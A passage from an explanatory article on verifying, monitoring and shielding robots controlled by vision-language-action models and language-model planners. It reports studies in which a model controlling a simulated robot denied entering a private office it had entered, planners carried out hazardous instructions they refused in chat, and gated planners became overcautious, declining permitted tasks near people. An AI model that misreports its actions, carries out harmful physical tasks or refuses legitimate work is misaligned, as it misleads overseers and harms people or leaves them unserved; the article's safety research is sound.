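In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduce this overhead by generating only two candidates. Their verifier, HDH, has fewer than a million parameters and learns from the VLA's own successes and failures. It doesn't take the instruction as input, so each task needs a separate verifier, which software selects using keywords in the instruction. HDH therefore estimates whether a burst will lead to success on a known task, but doesn't check that the burst matches what the user said.

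In simulation, HDH raised the average success rate from 78.8 to 82.3 per cent over 600 runs per method, a gain of about 21 successes that could be due to chance. The real-robot result is stronger, with 101 successes in 150 trials against 67 without the verifier. Success rates improved clearly on two of the three tasks, but the gain on a drawer task, from 19 to 26 out of 50, was not statistically significant. In simulation, HDH increased the median time per decision by 5.4 per cent, to 718 milliseconds. When Hsieh and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to choose between the same two candidates, each decision took 7.4 seconds and the average success rate was no higher.

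A verifier can also judge the predicted result instead of the commands. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a VLA first writes its next step in words, such as picking up the soup. The system samples ten longer action sequences, simulates each one, and shows GPT-4o the starting image, the predicted final image and the written step. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts. Using ten candidates instead of one raised success on unfamiliar combinations of tasks by 15 per cent, with a delay of 347 milliseconds.

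This method comes closest to checking a postcondition before the robot acts, because the written step describes what should be true at the end. But GPT-4o receives no images from the middle of the motion, so it could accept a sequence in which the arm spills a drink. The experiments also ran entirely in simulation, where copies of the simulator supplied the predictions. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the scene, and either could predict the wrong outcome.

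### Why the highest score is not a guarantee

A verifier that ranks candidates can only choose from what the policy proposes. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, π0.5 reached for a newly named object in 10.8 per cent of trials. If each sample independently had that chance of being correct, ten samples would include a correct one about 68 per cent of the time. But if the policy reaches for the wrong object every time in most scenes, ten samples are hardly better than one. Kwok and colleagues reword the instruction to try to get more varied proposals. Even so, software that always runs the highest-scoring candidate will run a bad one if all the candidates are bad.

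More candidates also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts one bad action in ten, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten bad candidates 65 per cent of the time. When Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer on a mix of correct and random actions, 76.5 per cent of the actions it accepted were correct. Choosing between two plausible ways to reach for a cup is probably harder than recognising a random movement.

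A score can also mislead when the policy or the task changes. RoboMonkey, an earlier verifier, learned from OpenVLA's actions. When Kwok and colleagues used it with π0, average success in familiar scenes fell from 41.5 to 7.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that another verifier, which estimates future reward, tracked progress well on familiar tasks but overestimated it on new combinations. The policy it guided succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on those combinations.

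A LEAP certificate lists the scenes and conditions it covers, so an engineer can look for a missing constraint or a belief that is too narrow. A learned score has no such list, so to support a claim about reliability, engineers have to test the policy and its verifier together as one skill, and repeat the test if either changes. In the best real-robot result for HDH, the robot put a soft toy on a plate in 47 of 50 trials. With 95 per cent confidence, that supports a reliability of about 85 per cent, below the 95 per cent that the cup contract requires.

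## Monitoring execution and stopping the robot

A robot whose skills succeed 85 per cent of the time will fail often in an ordinary kitchen, so its software has to detect failures as they happen. A monitor can judge only what has already taken place, so it settles each part of the cup contract at a different moment:

| Part of the contract | When a monitor can report it kept | When a monitor can report it broken |
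|---|---|---|
| Precondition | At the start | At the start |
| Invariant | When the skill ends | At the first step that breaks it |
| Postcondition | When the skill ends | When the skill ends |
| Time budget | When the skill ends in time | Once 20 seconds have passed |
| Allowance for failure, 5 per cent | Never from one run | Never from one run |

If the arm has touched nothing but the cup after 12 seconds, the invariant has held so far, but the arm could still knock over the glass a second later. The monitor would then report the violation only after the glass had moved. The grounding link can also fail. For example, a monitor that relies on a camera will miss a collision that the arm hides from view.

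### Measuring how close the robot came

A monitor can give earlier warning if it measures how close the robot is to breaking a rule. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, do this with signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and force. Each predicate compares a measurement with a limit, and the difference is the margin. A negative margin means that the robot has broken the condition. Simple rules combine the margins:

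> margin of "distance is at least 5 cm" = distance − 5 cm
>
> margin of "A and B" = the smaller of the two margins
>
> margin of "always A" = the smallest margin of A during the period
>
> margin of "eventually A" = the largest margin of A during the period

Suppose the gripper must always stay at least 5 centimetres from a glass and must come within 2 centimetres of the cup at some point in the next two seconds. The distances below are invented.

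| Time | Distance to glass | Margin | Distance to cup | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 cm | +9 cm | 20 cm | −18 cm |
| 0.5 s | 9 cm | +4 cm | 13 cm | −11 cm |
| 1 s | 6.5 cm | +1.5 cm | 7 cm | −5 cm |
| 1.5 s | 8 cm | +3 cm | 3 cm | −1 cm |
| 2 s | 12 cm | +7 cm | 1.5 cm | +0.5 cm |

The margin is 1.5 centimetres for the glass and 0.5 for the cup, so the margin for the whole rule is 0.5 centimetres.

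The margin also shows how large the measurement error can be before the verdict becomes unreliable. If the measured distance to the glass is accurate to within 1 centimetre, the gripper was never closer than 5.5 centimetres at the measured moments. If the error could be 2 centimetres, the gripper may have come within 4.5 centimetres and broken the rule despite the positive margin. In either case, it may have come closer between measurements. When a rule combines a distance limit with a force limit, an engineer has to put both margins on a common scale, because 1.5 centimetres can't be compared directly with 3 newtons.

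In STeP, GPT-5.4 turns the user's instruction into an STL formula, using predicates from a fixed library. Software splits the formula into subtasks and copies lasting constraints, such as avoiding an obstacle, into each one. A conventional controller then plans the movement and adjusts it ten times a second, partly to increase the margin over the next 1.6 seconds. The monitor requests a new plan from GPT-5.4 if a safety margin falls below a threshold or the time for a subtask runs out. A negative margin on an ordinary goal doesn't trigger a new plan, because a gripper reaching for a cup, for example, is bound to be too far away until it arrives.

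Torshizi and colleagues tested STeP on 49 combinations of a simulated task and an added constraint, such as a region to avoid or a deadline. STeP completed the task and kept every constraint in 80 per cent of them, and broke a constraint in the other 20 per cent. The success rate was 14 per cent for SmolVLA and 20 per cent for a version of STeP in which the language model wrote a cost function instead of a formula. A distant deadline hardly affects STeP's controller, which looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a robot that falls behind schedule may not catch up.

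In these simulations the predicates used the true positions of objects, so the results don't test the grounding link. In another experiment, where a physical arm located objects with a depth camera, STeP outperformed the cost-function version on all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points.

The margins can also help the planner find out what went wrong. In one simulated task, a ketchup bottle inside a drawer kept the drawer from closing. The record of margins showed that the drawer had stopped at a fixed position, which suggested an obstruction. With up to three new plans, STeP succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 when the language model received no history. The history also included images and joint positions, so the experiment does not show how much the margins contributed.

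### Asking a model whether the skill has worked

Many postconditions, such as "the cup is clean", have no simple measurement, so Thea and the system in Rui and colleagues' household study use a vision-language model to judge whether they hold.

The more often the model checks a run, the more likely it is to wrongly accept an unfinished action. In Thea's test, the rate of such errors was 13 per cent per check. At that rate, four checks would end the skill too early 44 per cent of the time if the errors were independent. They are probably not independent, because successive images of the same scene look alike, so the true figure may be lower.

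How far a planner can trust an acceptance also depends on how often the skill succeeds. Suppose the evaluator accepts every success and one failure in 15, as in Thea's test. If the skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 per cent of accepted runs are failures. If it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of accepted runs are failures. These figures are rough, because Thea's 2 errors on 30 failures are consistent with a true error rate from 1 to 22 per cent.

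The planner's own account is a poor substitute for a separate evaluator. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate does not predict ordinary behaviour, but it is a reason to check camera images or sensor records instead of asking the planner what happened.

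### Detecting failure from the policy itself

Other monitors check the policy's outputs for signs of trouble. Agia's dissertation describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. The first detects erratic behaviour by comparing successive predictions. Suppose a policy predicts its next 16 movements, carries out eight and then predicts again. The last eight movements of the old prediction and the first eight of the new one cover the same period. If the old prediction has the gripper moving left and the new one has it moving right, the policy is behaving inconsistently. The detector scores such disagreements and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The second detector uses a vision-language model to find runs in which the robot has stopped making progress.

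Sentinel needs no recordings of failures. An engineer can set a threshold for such a detector from successful runs alone, for instance by using the highest score from 19 of them. If the next successful run happens under the same conditions, the chance that it scores higher than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. This limits false alarms but doesn't show how many failures the detector will miss. The limit also no longer holds if the robot moves to a different kitchen.

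SAFE, a detector published in 2025, instead uses a VLA's internal activity to produce a single score for how likely the run is to fail. It learns from both successful and failed runs and is intended to work on tasks it was not trained on. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest caution in relying on internal activity, since it can represent the requested object correctly while the arm reaches for another.

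A detector of erratic behaviour also has no access to the contract. For example, when π0.5 put the bowl on the plate without any instruction, its predictions could have been consistent. These detectors are useful for finding a policy in difficulty, but the system still needs a postcondition check to determine whether the robot did the right task.

### Blocking an action or changing it

Reporting a violation afterwards is too late for rules such as "never enter the bathroom before the living room". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety chip that checks a proposed action before the robot carries it out. A person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formulas, which is easier than writing them. Software then converts the formulas into an automaton that tracks what the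 robot has done.

When the planner proposes an action, the software works out which state of the automaton the action would lead to. If the robot could no longer satisfy the rules from that state, the software blocks the action. A language model then generates an explanation of the violation, which the planner uses to choose again. The software also uses the automaton to check whether the robot may finish. Under the rule "You must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the robot may open the fridge but can't end the task while the door is open.

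Yang and colleagues state that the system can detect any violation in advance if it has "perfect truth value functions and transition model". This means it needs correct information about which propositions are true now and how each action will change them. Their simulated experiments took this information from the simulator. On a real robot, the same automaton would allow the task to end if the camera wrongly showed the fridge as closed.

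Blocking an action leaves the planner to find another, which may take too long for a robot that is already moving. A shield supplies the replacement. Rodríguez and Sánchez built one in *SafeTap* (2026) for a simulated four-legged robot controlled by commands in ordinary language. A language model encodes each command as 17 bits that specify features including gait, speed and turning direction. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. The rules are temporal formulas over both sets of bits, such as one that limits speed to level 3 on slippery ground.

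Before the robot starts, software treats the problem as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step the environment chooses the conditions and the robot chooses an action, and the robot loses if it breaks a rule. If the robot can always win, the software produces a shield that records which actions keep the robot in a winning position. At each step the shield passes the proposed action if it is safe and replaces it with a safe one if it is not. If the robot cannot always win, the rules cannot be guaranteed, and the engineer has to change them or the assumptions about the environment.

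This method can prevent violations that are still several steps away. In an invented example, a robot can slow down by at most four speed levels per step, the ground could turn icy at any moment, and the speed limit on ice is level 3. A check of the current step alone would allow level 8 on dry ground, but one step later the robot could be on ice at level 4. The shield therefore has to limit the robot to level 7 even on dry ground.

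The shield guarantees that the chosen actions satisfy the rules for every sequence of commands and every sequence of conditions that the environment model allows. This holds even for nonsensical commands, because the language model's output always passes through the shield. But the guarantee assumes that the sensors classify the conditions correctly, that the real environment stays within the environment model, and that the robot moves as commanded. If the sensors classify ice as flat ground, for example, the shield allows the robot to run across it.

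In 480 simulated runs, commands from a person led to 495 violations without the shield and none with it. With a language model as planner, there were 560 violations without the shield. Explaining the shield's corrections to the planner reduced the violations it would have caused to 356, so the shield was still needed. The shield took about a tenth of a millisecond per step. In a test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", it reduced the robot's average speed from 10.95 to 7.08.

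The zeros show that the shield worked as designed on the encoded conditions, but they don't test the encoding. Rodríguez and Sánchez say that a physical robot would add sensor noise, contact with the ground, and differences between real conditions and their encoded categories.

### When keeping the contract causes harm

A skill can satisfy its contract in a task that nobody should carry out. The contract for `place_in(phone, bowl)` may require only that the phone end up in the bowl. In a test reported in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 put a phone into a bowl of water as instructed. A monitor for that postcondition would have reported success. Detecting the problem requires a condition about water or a check of the request itself.

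Language models often recognise such dangers in conversation but act anyway when they control a robot. RoboHarm, a benchmark from the robot-testing group Robocurve, gives robots five hazardous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra completed the task in 60 of 100 trials and refused on safety grounds in two. MolmoAct2, a VLA, completed only six, but it had no way to refuse in words and often failed at the movement, so its low count is not evidence of caution.

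In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) kept the models and tasks the same and changed only how the models responded. Seven models refused 73 per cent of requests for written instructions, but only 19 per cent when they steered a simulated gripper. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. Missing information does not explain the difference. Given the same list of objects, the models refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70 samples when asked for a written plan, but never when they controlled the gripper. The benchmark has one wording for each of its five tasks, so the rates could change with different wording.

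Dangers are easier to catch if the software asks the model about them separately. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three hazardous household tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and completed it in four. When Grover showed it the starting images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 times and accepted all 15 harmless requests. Grover tested the question on recorded images, not on a running robot. Asking only before the first movement would also miss a hand that enters the basket later.

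### Three gates around the planner

LEASH, the system that Zhu and colleagues developed, repeats the safety check as the task proceeds. Like SafeGate, it examines the request before planning, but it also uses camera images at three points:

- The task gate checks the instruction before planning and can end the task.
- The action gate checks each action or skill that the planner proposes.
- The commit gate pauses a running skill just before the gripper opens or the robot pours something.

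At each gate, a fast decision model called Jev returns a safety score between 0 and 1, and software blocks the step if the score is too low. After a blocked action, the planner looks at the scene again and proposes another. The planner and the gates receive the same 13 safety rules. In the comparison runs, the planner does not have these rules.

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their benchmark RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some tasks are inherently dangerous requests. In others, the robot has to find a safer route, react to a person or pet that suddenly appears, ignore a malicious note, or remember an earlier warning about an allergy. People reviewed every run and counted it as harmful if the robot caused damage or created a situation likely to cause it, such as carrying milk over a power strip. A safe success usually means completing the task without harm,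 but for dangerous requests it means refusing.

| Planner | Harmful runs, simulation | Safe successes, simulation | Harmful runs, physical robot | Safe successes, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 of 13 | 9 → 11 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 of 13 | 6 → 11 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 of 13 | 8 → 11 of 13 |
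| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 → 0 of 13 | 7 → 11 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 → 5 of 13 | 3 → 7 of 13 |

Each cell gives the result without LEASH, then the result with it. Harm fell for every planner, but 13 physical runs without harm show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of harm on such tasks is below about 21 per cent.

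The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the written rules. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the unsafe requests, and Astra and Sol refused the remaining requests that were dangerous in themselves. The rules probably account for much of the improvement, at least with planners that follow them. GPT-6 Luna often broke the rules, and at least 25 of its unsafe actions passed the action gate.

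With Astra and Sol, more than 99.9 per cent of the actions that the later gates approved were safe, partly because the planners proposed few dangerous actions. The robot never carried out the rejected actions, so nobody could determine how many of them would have been safe. By contrast, the handoff study's reported audit covered rejections but not approvals.

The effect on useful work is less favourable than the totals suggest, because refusals of dangerous requests count as successes and account for much of the improvement. On the remaining simulated tasks, Astra's safe successes fell from 141 to 136 of 189 runs, while Sol's rose from 125 to 130. Astra's fall came from tasks with several requests, where its safe successes dropped from 30 to 22 of 45.

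For these two planners, LEASH increased the average time per run from 245 to 249 seconds, and the gates cost about half a cent per run. Each gate call takes 1.5 to 2 seconds, so ten calls would add 15 to 20 seconds. The net increase was smaller, probably because some runs ended earlier or needed fewer actions.

On the physical robot, the better planners became too cautious near people. Without LEASH, all except Grok declined to move a cleaver around a hand or bring a person a knife, and none completed either task with LEASH. They began at once when the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip.

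The action gate checks a long VLA skill only before it starts, and the commit gate checks only pouring and the opening of the gripper. If the arm swings towards someone in between, neither gate checks the movement.

### Limits on speed, force and distance

People should be protected from a swinging robot arm even if the model misunderstands the scene. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for safety layers, such as zones around people, that work even when the AI is wrong. These layers can limit the arm's speed and force, or stop it when somebody comes too close.

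Safety standards for robots have long required controls of this kind. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires a protective stop, which a device such as a laser scanner can trigger, and a separate emergency stop for people to press. Its 2025 edition also covers robots that share a workspace with people. One permitted method limits the force and pressure of any contact. Another makes the robot keep far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form:

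> minimum distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + allowance for measurement error

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to stop, and the measurement allowance is 10 centimetres, the required minimum distance between them is 99 centimetres. If the arm moves at half the speed with the same braking force, it stops in half the time and the required distance falls to 59 centimetres. The calculation doesn't use the instruction or the plan, so a misunderstanding by the planner cannot change it.

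The safety functions also have to be reliable. The default reliability level in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Thea's evaluator is far less reliable than that, so an evaluator like it can supplement a protective stop but not replace it. A household robot would normally come under ISO 13482, the standard SafeGate draws on, which also covers protective stops and limits on speed and force.

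These limits protect people from the arm's movement, but a slow, gentle arm with nobody nearby could satisfy all of them and still put the phone in the water. Stopping immediately can also be the wrong response. In one RoboRisk task, a person reaches towards a mug while the robot is pouring hot water into it. If the arm freezes, water keeps flowing from the tilted kettle, so the robot has to turn the kettle upright before it stops.
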